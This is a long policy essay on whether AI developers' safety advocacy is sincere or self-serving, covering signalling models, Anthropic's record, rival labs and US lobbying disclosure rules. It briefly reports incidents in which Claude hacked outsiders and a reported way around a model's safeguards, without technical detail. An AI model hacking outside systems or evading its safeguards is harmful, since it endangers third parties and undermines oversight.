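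That is fairly strong evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures. Newspaper readers can easily worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends its hearings on biological weapons has less time for software used in hiring. To find out whether attention to one subject reduces attention to the other, researchers would need to track hearings, bills and enforcement on both over several years.

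The news articles offer a little more evidence. Birhane and colleagues grouped the arguments that accompanied capture into 11 narratives. None was about extinction, even though the sample covered the British summit on AI safety. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). The people who read the articles for the study may have overlooked extinction warnings because they were looking for arguments against regulation. Still, the companies and officials in these articles seem to have relied mainly on familiar business complaints.

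### How close the studies come to showing capture

The table compares the four empirical studies with Carpenter and Moss's requirements.

| Study | Public interest | Change in policy | Industry action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | Broad values such as safety and human rights | Not measured | Mechanisms reported in the news, with no test of their effect |
| Tran and colleagues | Not defined | Not measured | Citations in comments, with no test of their effect |
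| Wei and colleagues | 14 different goals, with no choice between them | Mostly feared for the future | Methods described by experts |
| Tanglis and O’Grady | Regulation that protects the public from AI's harms | Congress's failure to act | Number of lobbyists, with no test of their effect |

All four have evidence of industry action, but none shows that the action caused a change in policy.

These studies do little to distinguish the companies that warn about AI from those that do not. Birhane and colleagues put OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia in a single category, "Big AI". They also selected Reuters stories by headline keywords, which included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia but not Anthropic. Tran and colleagues compare businesses with universities and other groups, but do not compare AI companies with each other. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation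 in public are much less supportive in private, but they do not compare individual companies on this.

Tanglis and O'Grady, who list clients by name, found similar numbers of lobbyists reporting AI issues for Google (45) and Andreessen Horowitz (42), although the head of Google's AI laboratory warns of losing control of AI and Marc Andreessen dismisses such fears. OpenAI and Anthropic had too few lobbyists to appear among the 30 largest clients. Both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that has lobbied the White House and also includes many of the larger technology companies. Companies that disagree about the dangers of AI therefore pay for some of the same lobbying, at least on data centres.

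Public comments would be a good place to look for differences between AI companies, because several often answer the same questions from the same agency. A researcher could record what each company asked for and compare the requests with what the agency did.

Case studies of single bills can come closer to proving influence than counts can. Anthropic's 2024 letter about SB 1047 clearly shows industry action, and it plausibly caused many of the changes Wiener made to the bill within weeks.

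It is much harder to establish whether those changes went against the public interest, because people disagree about whether California should have had the power to act before a catastrophe. Newsom also vetoed the bill, so it produced no regulation. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires that a company knowingly push policy away from the public interest, and even a complete record of the letters and amendments would not establish what Anthropic believed when it asked for the changes.

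## How can an outsider tell sincere advocacy from influence-seeking?

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives, but they can ask how much a statement or sacrifice would have harmed a company that did not mean it. Economists have worked out fairly precisely how much this test can reveal. It gives mixed results for the frontier developers, and it is much better at detecting lies than at detecting sincere beliefs that happen to suit the believer.

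### Why talk is cheap

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied an adviser who knows something a decision-maker does not and can say anything without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk. How much the decision-maker can learn depends on how closely their goals align.

Suppose officials want the strictness of a rule to match the danger of AI, with both measured from 0 to 100 and every level of danger equally likely. A developer knows the true level but always wants the rule to be 10 points stricter than officials do, because strict rules hurt its rivals. If officials took the developer's reports literally, it would report 60 when the truth was 50. Officials would learn to discount its reports, so it would exaggerate more.

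In Crawford and Sobel's model, only vague messages remain credible. At best, the developer in the example can credibly tell officials whether the danger is below or above 30. Officials then set a strictness of 15 or 65, the midpoint of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the developer wants a strictness of 40, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. If the gap between the two sides were only 2 points, the developer could credibly distinguish five levels of danger. With a gap of 25 points or more, officials could learn nothing from the developer.

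Real officials have a harder problem because they don't know the size of the gap, or even its direction. A developer that wants to burden its competitors will exaggerate the danger, while one that fears regulation will play it down.

### Why sacrifices are more informative

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how actions can reveal things about people that their words can't. More capable workers find it easier to earn a degree. If the degree is hard enough, only they will think the higher wage it brings is worth the effort, so employers can infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

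An AI company's support for a law that would cost it money can be evidence of sincerity, but that evidence weakens as a reputation for safety becomes more valuable. Suppose a law would cost a developer $100 million, and supporting it would improve the developer's reputation by an amount worth $50 million. A company that cared only about money would lose $50 million by supporting the law, so it would keep quiet. A company that also valued the reduction in risk at $80 million would consider itself $30 million better off, so it would support the law. But if the better reputation were worth $120 million, both companies would support the law, and an outsider couldn't use their support to tell them apart.

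Individuals can also give evidence of their sincerity by making personal sacrifices. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt", he added in a post that LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reproduces. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, he later pledged to donate his equity. Because Coxon gave up a job and promised to give up a good deal of money, his account of his colleagues' beliefs is more credible than the same words from a chief executive who is about to sell shares.

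### How much an endorsement should change an outsider's mind

We can measure how strongly an action suggests sincerity by dividing the chance that a sincere company would take it by the chance that an influence-seeking one would. Multiplying the initial odds that the company is sincere by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

The table uses invented numbers and starts from even odds. "Sincere" here means the company would want the rule even if it gained nothing from it, so a sincere company may still profit.

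| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if influence-seeking | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs a rule it already meets | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Backs a rule that would hurt it | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |
| Declines to back a rule that would hurt it | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 39% |

Backing the painful rule raises the probability that a company is sincere well above 50%, while backing the easy rule barely changes it. Declining to back the painful rule is weaker evidence against sincerity, because a sincere company may think the rule is badly designed.

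Ten easy endorsements may be little better evidence of sincerity than one, because a company that has decided to look responsible will probably make all ten. If each were independent evidence, together they would raise the probability that the company is sincere to 86%.

Illinois's SB 315 was a fairly easy bill for Anthropic to support, since its own representative said that leading companies already did what the bill required. The Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every 120 days would be harder for Anthropic to support.

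### Six tests

| Test | Evidence of sincerity | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | It backs a rule that would cut its profits or delay its products | Back a costly bill that is sure to fail, or one that has already passed |
| Public and private requests | Its lobbyists ask for what its chief executive asks for in public | Keep the public request vague, or let a trade group do the weakening |
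| Who bears the burden | The rule binds the company at least as tightly as its competitors | Pick requirements that look equal but that competitors find harder to meet |
| Conduct without a law | It already does what it wants to make compulsory | Adopt a practice while it is cheap and drop it when it becomes expensive |
| Outside checks | Evaluators decide what to examine and can publish what they find | Choose friendly evaluators or limit their access |
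| Response to correction | It changes the disputed text or practice | Apologise and change little, or start from an extreme position and concede ground |

The tests can conflict. A company that already does what it wants the law to require passes the test of conduct, but the law would then burden it very little. A sincere company won't necessarily pass every test on every issue.

Outsiders struggle to compare a company's public and private requests because they rarely see the private ones. Companies also lobby for ordinary commercial reasons. Mother Jones found that Anthropic had spent at least $90,000 in a year lobbying in California for policies that favour building data centres. That lobbying doesn't contradict Anthropic's warnings, but its safety essays give a rather incomplete picture of what its lobbyists do.

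Companies can also give outside evaluators less access than they promised. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have done some good by letting evaluators in, but that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised in September. He partly attributes this to the need to protect intellectual property. The companies do have that need, but they had it just as much when they made the promise.

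### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026, after Anthropic defended its draft bill, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things the company had done and asked what kind of company it really was. Amodei answered him at length on X. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the list and the reply. The last column of the table applies the tests.

| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer | Value as evidence |
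|---|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slowdown | Almost none, since any developer wants cheaper computing |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Ordinary business | Weak, because Anthropic has always said it must stay at the frontier |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | Moderate, because Anthropic warns about AI building its successors |
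| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Dropping the commitment to pause alone | The company needed flexibility | Strong evidence that its voluntary promises can change |
| A separate, weaker safety framework for legal compliance | The company needed flexibility | Fairly strong, because California enforces the framework a company files under its law |
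| A letter blaming hacking incidents involving Claude on a misconfiguration | Anthropic could have handled it better | Strong, because Congress relied on the company for the facts, though Anthropic later walked the letter back |
| The remark "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord | Anthropic could have handled it better | Weak, because it repeats the company's long-standing argument |
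| The draft bill | Anthropic could have handled it better | Strong, because the text was weaker than the public proposals |

Amodei's point about timing is fair for chips and computing deals, which take years to arrange. It is less convincing for research led by Claude, because Anthropic could have cut that back as soon as he called for a slower pace.

He also offered his own list of sacrifices and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's examples. The best evidence on his list is Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China and its strict filters on biological questions. Both turn away paying customers and go beyond what the law requires. *Kayfable* (Alberto, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, it angered users by sending questions about biology, cybersecurity, AI research and distillation to a weaker model. The filter on distillation also made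 Anthropic's work harder to copy, so not every restriction was a sacrifice.

Amodei also cited the delay to Mythos. Holding back a finished model loses sales, but publicly calling it too dangerous to release is also very good advertising.

Supporting SB 53 probably hurt Anthropic more through political hostility than through compliance costs, which were small. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. If so, that would be much better evidence of sincerity than the endorsement, and the people who negotiated the bill could confirm it. His June essay and Anthropic's support for export controls are weaker evidence, because publishing an essay takes little sacrifice and the controls hold back competitors.

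Anthropic's detailed safety reports are stronger evidence of sincerity than they might seem, because a developer that wanted only good publicity would leave out anything embarrassing. Mowshowitz finds that these reports, like those from OpenAI and sometimes Google, often contain things that embarrass the company.

The last item is a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. That stake would be worth about $75 billion at the valuation of the company's November share offering. A gift that large is strong evidence that the company will give up money, but outsiders can learn very little from it about whether a particular bill is written in the public interest.

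Comparing the two lists cannot settle the argument, because each man picked examples that helped his case. Mowshowitz thinks none of the decisions Amodei listed was a nefarious scheme, but that other considerations forced the company to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. If he is right, those sacrifices are not evidence of the company's motives.

### Which costs came from advocacy?

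Anthropic's two most visible losses of 2026 came from disputes with the government. In February the Defense Department demanded that the company drop some limits on military use of Claude, including its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and designated it a "supply chain risk", which could also deter defence contractors. The legal fight was continuing in November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

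The Decoder reported in 2025, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department. That is about 1.2% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz's *AI #190* gives for the third quarter of 2026 alone. But in February Anthropic could not know how fast its revenue would grow or how many other customers the designation would drive away. The refusal was a serious risk, and it is good evidence that the company will risk losing business to keep a limit it believes in. However, Anthropic was defending the terms on which it sold its own product, not advocating for a law.

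The June episode is weaker evidence. In Alberto's account, Amazon's chief executive told the government on 11 June about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials reportedly pressed Anthropic to fix the model or shut it down, and the company refused, arguing that people had exaggerated the danger. The government then used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the model, and the next day the company withdrew it from everyone. Access to the two affected models resumed on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

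Counting this as a sacrifice for safety would be odd, since the government was asking for more caution than Anthropic thought necessary. Alberto suspects that the company refused partly because it benefits from looking like a martyr, but that seems unlikely. He concedes that fixing one such weakness tends to leave others, and a company has cheaper ways to win sympathy than taking its best model off the market for nearly three weeks.

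The costs that clearly came from advocacy are smaller. Anthropic's $40 million in gifts to Public First Action was about 0.25 per cent of its revenue for that quarter. Its advocacy also annoyed the Trump administration, and officials who were already hostile may have treated the company more harshly in February and June because of it. If so, advocacy indirectly caused some of those losses, but nobody outside the government can say how much.

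Anthropic has also gained from its reputation for caution. Its public warnings appealed to engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice. In November investors paid more than $81 billion for Anthropic shares, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares rose 5% on 30 November, the day the company announced that it had delayed training its next model, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Actualno. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

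Most of Anthropic's value surely comes from selling good models rather than from its reputation for safety. But that reputation is now worth so much that outsiders should be less impressed by a sacrifice of a few hundred million dollars than they would have been in 2023.

### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic made its promise to pause in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. The new Responsible Scaling Policy replaces it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals on which the company publicly grades itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

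Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) compares these dates with Anthropic's value, about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The article sensibly doesn't infer a motive from the dates, but they do show why the original promise was weaker evidence than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic's models were far from the level at which it would have had to pause, so the promise required it to give up very little at the time.

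In an earlier case, Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to define the fourth of its safety levels before any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the full definition, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. That policy did not include the detailed warning signs Anthropic had originally promised.

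Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks that in February Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. If she is right, Anthropic still kept most of its safety marketing. After Coxon resigned in September, the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited the same scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

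Kaplan's explanation is coherent, but a sincere company stuck in a race might well have dropped the promise, and so might a company that had never meant it. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes the wider danger as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which leads companies to loosen their commitments further.

Anthropic's next actions are better evidence, but mixed. In his June and November essays, Amodei asked for a law that could stop any developer's dangerous models, but the October draft would have made stopping them very hard.

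Anthropic's recent delay is more informative than another promise would have been. The company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, transferred dozens of technical staff to safety work and plans to add more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. That description is more honest than the 2023 promise turned out to be, but it also means nobody can hold Anthropic to the steps next year.

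### "Anthropic is not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released the MisAnthropic Statement. Its signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", of weakening its safety commitments, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within days, according to the center's *AISN #86*.

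The signatories include people who want to stop advanced AI and people who want to speed it up. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) names the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, alongside the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Such a mixed group is unlikely to share one hidden motive, but some of them would benefit if Anthropic's reputation fell, and the signatories may not agree on what a safe company would do. Exame also notes that they are judging the company's conduct and have not tested its models.

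The charge about racing is the best supported. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed the statement, said that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improving AI in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private. The contrast is real but not secret, since anyone can read both the boast and the warning in the prospectus.

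The Center for AI Safety's claim that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York is only partly right. Anthropic did get California's SB 1047 softened, and it criticised the first version of New York's RAISE Act. But it also supported a Massachusetts proposal that is stricter than any state's law.

The Center for AI Safety also says that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the only funders of AI safety work, and that researchers are therefore afraid to criticise the company. Even if that is an exaggeration, silence or praise from people who hope for Anthropic's money is weak evidence that the company is sincere. By the same reasoning, the center risked losing funding when it attacked Anthropic, which suggests that its criticism is sincere.

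Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. In an essay twelve days later, Amodei answered some of the charges without naming the statement. He denied that the "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He said that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, but admitted that it also speeds everyone up and that the company has made many mistakes. He added that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission.

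In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. If they are right, it hardly matters whether Anthropic is more careful or more sincere than its rivals, because no company is careful enough. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not explain why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong.

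### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's recent positions are better evidence of sincerity than its longer record. It testified for mandatory audits in Illinois while senators could still change the bill, but it endorsed four California bills only after they had passed. Its public and private requests have differed, most clearly in Europe in 2022. Its president also funded a super PAC that attacked the author of a safety law, although OpenAI itself gave nothing.

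OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in a passage quoted by the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* that the company is pursuing self-improving AI because that is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". This unusual candor suggests that OpenAI isn't only trying to look responsible, but it doesn't rule out pure ambition, since a purely ambitious company would give the same reason.

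Altman promised evaluators employee-like access shortly after Amodei did. By November, Mowshowitz described OpenAI's evaluators as "somewhat embedded". Earlier in the year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models. That check would have been harder to game because each company would have had a reason to find the other's faults. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and Mowshowitz found its explanation inadequate. Without knowing why OpenAI fired them, outsiders cannot treat the firings as proof that it punishes criticism, but they have reason to ask for a fuller explanation.

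Coxon has seen both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff have not really absorbed what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff understand it but are "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, Anthropic is the more sincere company, but he thinks neither is acting responsibly.

Google DeepMind has given outsiders much less to judge. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #152* that Hassabis was discussing a conditional pause in January 2026. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis replied that "the direction is correct" but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Google also published a substantial safety report with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October, but this was not purely voluntary because Californian law now requires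 a report with each new frontier model.

Google gave up little by doing any of this. Hassabis may well be as worried as he says, but he does not control Alphabet's lobbying or its release schedule, so his sincerity is weak evidence of what the company will support.

Musk's warnings are older than most, and he backed SB 1047 when it was unpopular in the industry. In September he suggested that AI companies review each other's models, but he did not explicitly commit xAI to outside evaluators, according to LBC.

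### Believing what it pays to believe

People who know these companies mostly think their leaders mean what they say. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on years of covering technology companies to judge that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's account of what people there believe and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

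That makes simple lying unlikely, at least at Anthropic, but people can sincerely come to believe what suits them. A commentary excerpted by White in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* argues that the company's safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". According to the commentary, Anthropic's people really think they are the only ones worried enough about superintelligence, so one decision after another seems excusable to them.

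The six tests are not good at detecting someone who has persuaded himself that the world needs his company to win. He will say the same thing in private as in public, and will make real sacrifices for it. He may also reject criticism in good faith, because he thinks the critics don't understand the stakes.

A better check is whether Amodei said in advance what would change his mind. His promise to stop if safe AI turned out to be impossible would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if he named the test results that would convince him and let someone outside Anthropic judge whether the tests had produced them. Anthropic's old commitment to pause came closer to this than anything that has replaced it.

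The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but argues that their sincerity makes the company more harmful. In remarks quoted by Albergotti, he says that when such people build AI anyway, they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. On this view, a cynical company would do less harm because it would reassure fewer people.

### When does motive matter?

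Many decisions don't depend on whether the advocacy is sincere. A rule that requires companies to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours will work equally well whether its supporters are motivated by fear or greed. Alberto, for example, accepts the worries in Amodei's September essay at face value and looks for flaws in the plan, though some readers thought the essay was marketing for the share offering.

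Arguing about motives can also distract legislators from what a bill says. They should pass or reject it on its merits, whether the company proposing it is selfish or sincere. Critics of Anthropic's October draft could show that it made dangerous models hard to stop, even if they couldn't establish whether the company had been selfish, careless or afraid of a hostile president.

A company's motive matters when officials have to take its word for something. The letter to Congress on Calvin's list is an example. Anthropic had told legislators that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals. Legislators had no easy way to check this. If the company was inclined to protect itself, they should have discounted the explanation heavily. Anthropic later walked it back, which suggests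 that some skepticism was warranted.

A company's sincerity also matters when a law lets it decide later what to do. Under California's SB 53, for example, developers write their own safety frameworks, so a sincere company might tighten its framework as its models became more dangerous, while another might keep it vague. The more discretion a law gives a company, the more legislators need to know about that company, and its past conduct is a better guide than its chief executive's essays.

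## What do disclosure rules reveal, and what do they miss?

Companies that lobby the US government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised, but not what they asked for. Election filings name the large donors to super PACs, unless the money passes through a nonprofit first. The European Union publishes vaguer spending figures, but people there can request the documents lobbyists sent to officials. No American rule required Anthropic to tell the public that it had drafted an AI bill for Congress.

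### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 sets the federal disclosure rules, and the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains how to comply. A lobbyist is someone who is paid by a client, contacts officials more than once, and spends at least 20% of her time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A company that employs a lobbyist must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying.

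Plenty of influence falls outside these definitions. One of the guidance's examples is a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One talks to officials but spends 15% of her time on lobbying, while the other spends 25% of his time on it but never contacts anyone in government. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays.

A chief executive who occasionally travels to Washington isn't a lobbyist under the disclosure rules. If his company is registered, it must include the cost of the trip and of the hours an assistant spent on his talking points in its lobbying total, but it doesn't have to name him. Altman's meetings with congressional leaders in June 2026 would therefore appear in OpenAI's report only as a small part of that total.

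The law also covers only some officials. In the executive branch, these are mainly the President, White House staff, political appointees and senior military officers. A developer could probably discuss testing standards with a career scientist at the Commerce Department without making a "lobbying contact". This gap is serious for AI because so much depends on technical standards that career staff help write.

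### What a report contains

A company registered to lobby must file a report within 20 days after the end of each quarter. The report gives the company's total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the specific issues and bills its lobbyists worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the lobbyists' names. When the company first lists a lobbyist, it must also disclose any senior government or congressional job that person held in the previous 20 years.

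The disclosure form has no space for the side the company took, the officials it met or any text it gave them. The company also does not have to break down its spending by subject.

The Clerk wants each entry to be clear enough for a reader to understand the issue without looking anything up, so a bill number alone is not enough. But this guidance is not legally binding. The Clerk and the Secretary of the Senate can only report incorrect or false filings to the US attorney in Washington, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. The US attorney has little reason to pursue a company because its entries are vague.

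Trade associations file their own reports. They generally have to name a member only if it pays more than $5,000 towards lobbying in a quarter and helps direct it. Even then, a list of members on the association's website is usually enough.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) gives an example of corporate influence that lobbying filings can miss. Filings by the Semiconductor Industry Association show that it spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025 and that its main target was the Commerce Department. A former official of the association told CBS that Nvidia had come to dominate it. Nvidia reportedly overruled the group even when it wanted to tell officials that it recognised their national security concerns.

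### Why two totals for the same quarter disagree

Businesses can calculate their lobbying costs in two ways. Method A follows the lobbying law and counts contacts with federal officials and the work behind them. Method C follows the tax code, which also counts state lobbying and advertising that urges the public to contact legislators, but covers fewer officials in the executive branch. (Method B is a similar option for charities.)

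Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying Congress, $300,000 lobbying state legislatures and $200,000 on advertisements asking people to call their senators. It would report $1 million under Method A and $1.5 million under Method C.

Of the three companies Infobae compared, only Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying. Its total for the third quarter of 2026 was slightly higher than Anthropic's, but because of this difference in definitions, the totals don't prove that Nvidia spent more on federal lobbying.

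POGO put the three companies' spending at $7.5 million, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. The choice of method can't explain the difference because each company makes that choice before it files, so POGO must have included something besides the filed totals.

The most likely explanation is double counting. When a company hires a lobbying firm, the firm reports the fee as income, and the company must also include it in its own total. If a company spends $1.5 million on its own staff and pays a firm $500,000, the company reports $2 million and the firm reports $500,000. Someone who adds both reports will get $2.5 million.

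POGO also reported that spending had risen 22% since the second quarter and nearly 60% in a year, so we can calculate its totals for those earlier quarters. The table compares these totals with the companies' own filings, in millions of dollars. The 2025 filing figures come from Axios, except OpenAI's $920,000, which comes from Legis1. The filing figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

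| Quarter | Companies' own filings | POGO's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about 3.8 | about 4.7 | about 0.9 |
| Q2 2026 | about 4.4 | about 6.1 | about 1.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 5.79 | 7.5 | about 1.7 |

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the companies' own totals rose by about 31%, but the gap hardly changed. We would expect this if the gap consisted of fees to outside firms, which often charge a fixed monthly amount. Figures for Nvidia alone also fit this explanation. Infobae put the company's 2025 spending at $6 million, while CBS News, citing federal filings, put it at nearly $5 million.

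This is not proof, and the one outside firm that congress.wiki lists for Anthropic reported an average of only $60,000 per filing, so other firms would have to account for nearly all of the gap. Anyone could check by adding up the third-quarter reports that outside firms filed for the three companies. If those come to about $1.7 million, $5.79 million is the right total. POGO would then still be right that spending is growing fast, but it would have understated the latest quarterly rise.

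### Could a reader have found Anthropic's draft bill?

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for April to June 2026 is unusually detailed. It covers the quarter in which the company published its Advanced AI Framework, which became the basis for a later bill.

| Part of the report | What Anthropic entered | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1.97 million | How much went on AI safety, and how much on chips or military contracts |
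| Subject areas | Seven, including computing, defence, health and labour | Which mattered most to the company |
| Specific issues | 25 entries under computing, all repeated under science | Whether it supported or opposed each bill |
| Bodies contacted | Both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments | Which legislators or officials it met |
| Lobbyists | Seven names | Whether Amodei took part, or which of the seven used to work in government |

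The column for former government jobs is blank, although at least three of the seven had held such jobs. Anthropic had disclosed those jobs in its first-quarter report and did not have to list them again. Someone who read only the later report would miss the company's links to government.

Two of the 25 entries could cover work on a safety bill: "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and one on AI oversight. A careful reader in July could have guessed that Anthropic was discussing its new framework with Congress, but not that anyone was turning it into a bill.

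Anthropic could have been more specific, since a company can name a bill that exists only as a draft. The same report lists an "AI National Security Safeguards Act" without a bill number, presumably because nobody had introduced it yet.

The third-quarter report revealed little more. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) summarises it and mentions no draft bill. Even a clear entry would have added little, because the report was due on 20 October, four days after Politico published the draft. If Anthropic first showed the text to Congress in October, the report covering that work is not due until 20 January 2027.

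### Reading OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* for the last quarter of 2025 is far less informative, because its entry under computing lists a few broad subjects but no bill or provision. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, so listing "artificial intelligence" does little to show which legislation OpenAI lobbied on.

In the same quarter, Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. OpenAI had asked for relief from such laws earlier that year, but readers can't tell from the entry whether its lobbyists raised the subject again. The entry doesn't seem to meet the Clerk's standard. If the lobbyists discussed a particular bill, the company should have named it.

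By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's filings gave more detail and listed antitrust protection for companies that share information. Gold's headline about the filings featured the AI laboratories' interest in antitrust. OpenAI almost certainly wanted the antitrust protection, because it would be unlikely to lobby against its own legal protection. A vaguer entry, such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", doesn't show what a company wanted.

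### Election filings

The public knows about the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future because super PACs must name their donors. Conventional corporate PACs must do so too. In April 2026 Anthropic set up a corporate PAC, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, giving up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

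A 501(c)(4) organisation files an annual tax return, and the public version leaves out donors' names. With the usual extension, a group that follows the calendar year can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, a year after that year's election.

When a nonprofit such as Public First Action gives money to a super PAC, the filing lists only the nonprofit. Federal law forbids contributing in someone else's name, so a nonprofit that existed only to pass on one donor's money could be breaking the law. But a group with many donors and its own programmes can say the gift came from its general funds, which outsiders will find very hard to disprove.

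The public knows about Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action because the company announced them. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterms. Such a count can include gifts to nonprofits only when someone has revealed them, so the real total could well be higher. The center wants stronger transparency rules to make the money easier to follow.

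Registered companies and their lobbyists also report certain political contributions twice a year, including gifts of $200 or more to federal candidates and parties, and payments for events that honour officials. In these reports, a company would have to list the cost of a dinner honouring a senator, but not a $20 million gift to an advocacy group like Public First Action.

### State filings and public comments

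In California, companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State that list their spending and the bills they lobbied on. Like the federal reports, these do not show which side a company took. But the legislature's bill analyses usually list the organisations that have registered support or opposition, so a reader can often work out a company's position by combining the two sources. State records are also the place to look for spending such as Anthropic's on data-centre policy in California.

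New York's lobbyists report every two months and must identify the person, agency or legislative body they approached. This is more than federal rules require, but lobbyists still don't have to disclose what they asked for. A report on the RAISE Act could show that a company had lobbied the governor's office, but not whether it wanted her to remove the ban on risky releases. The public learned of Anthropic's objections to the bill's first version because Jack Clark chose to voice them.

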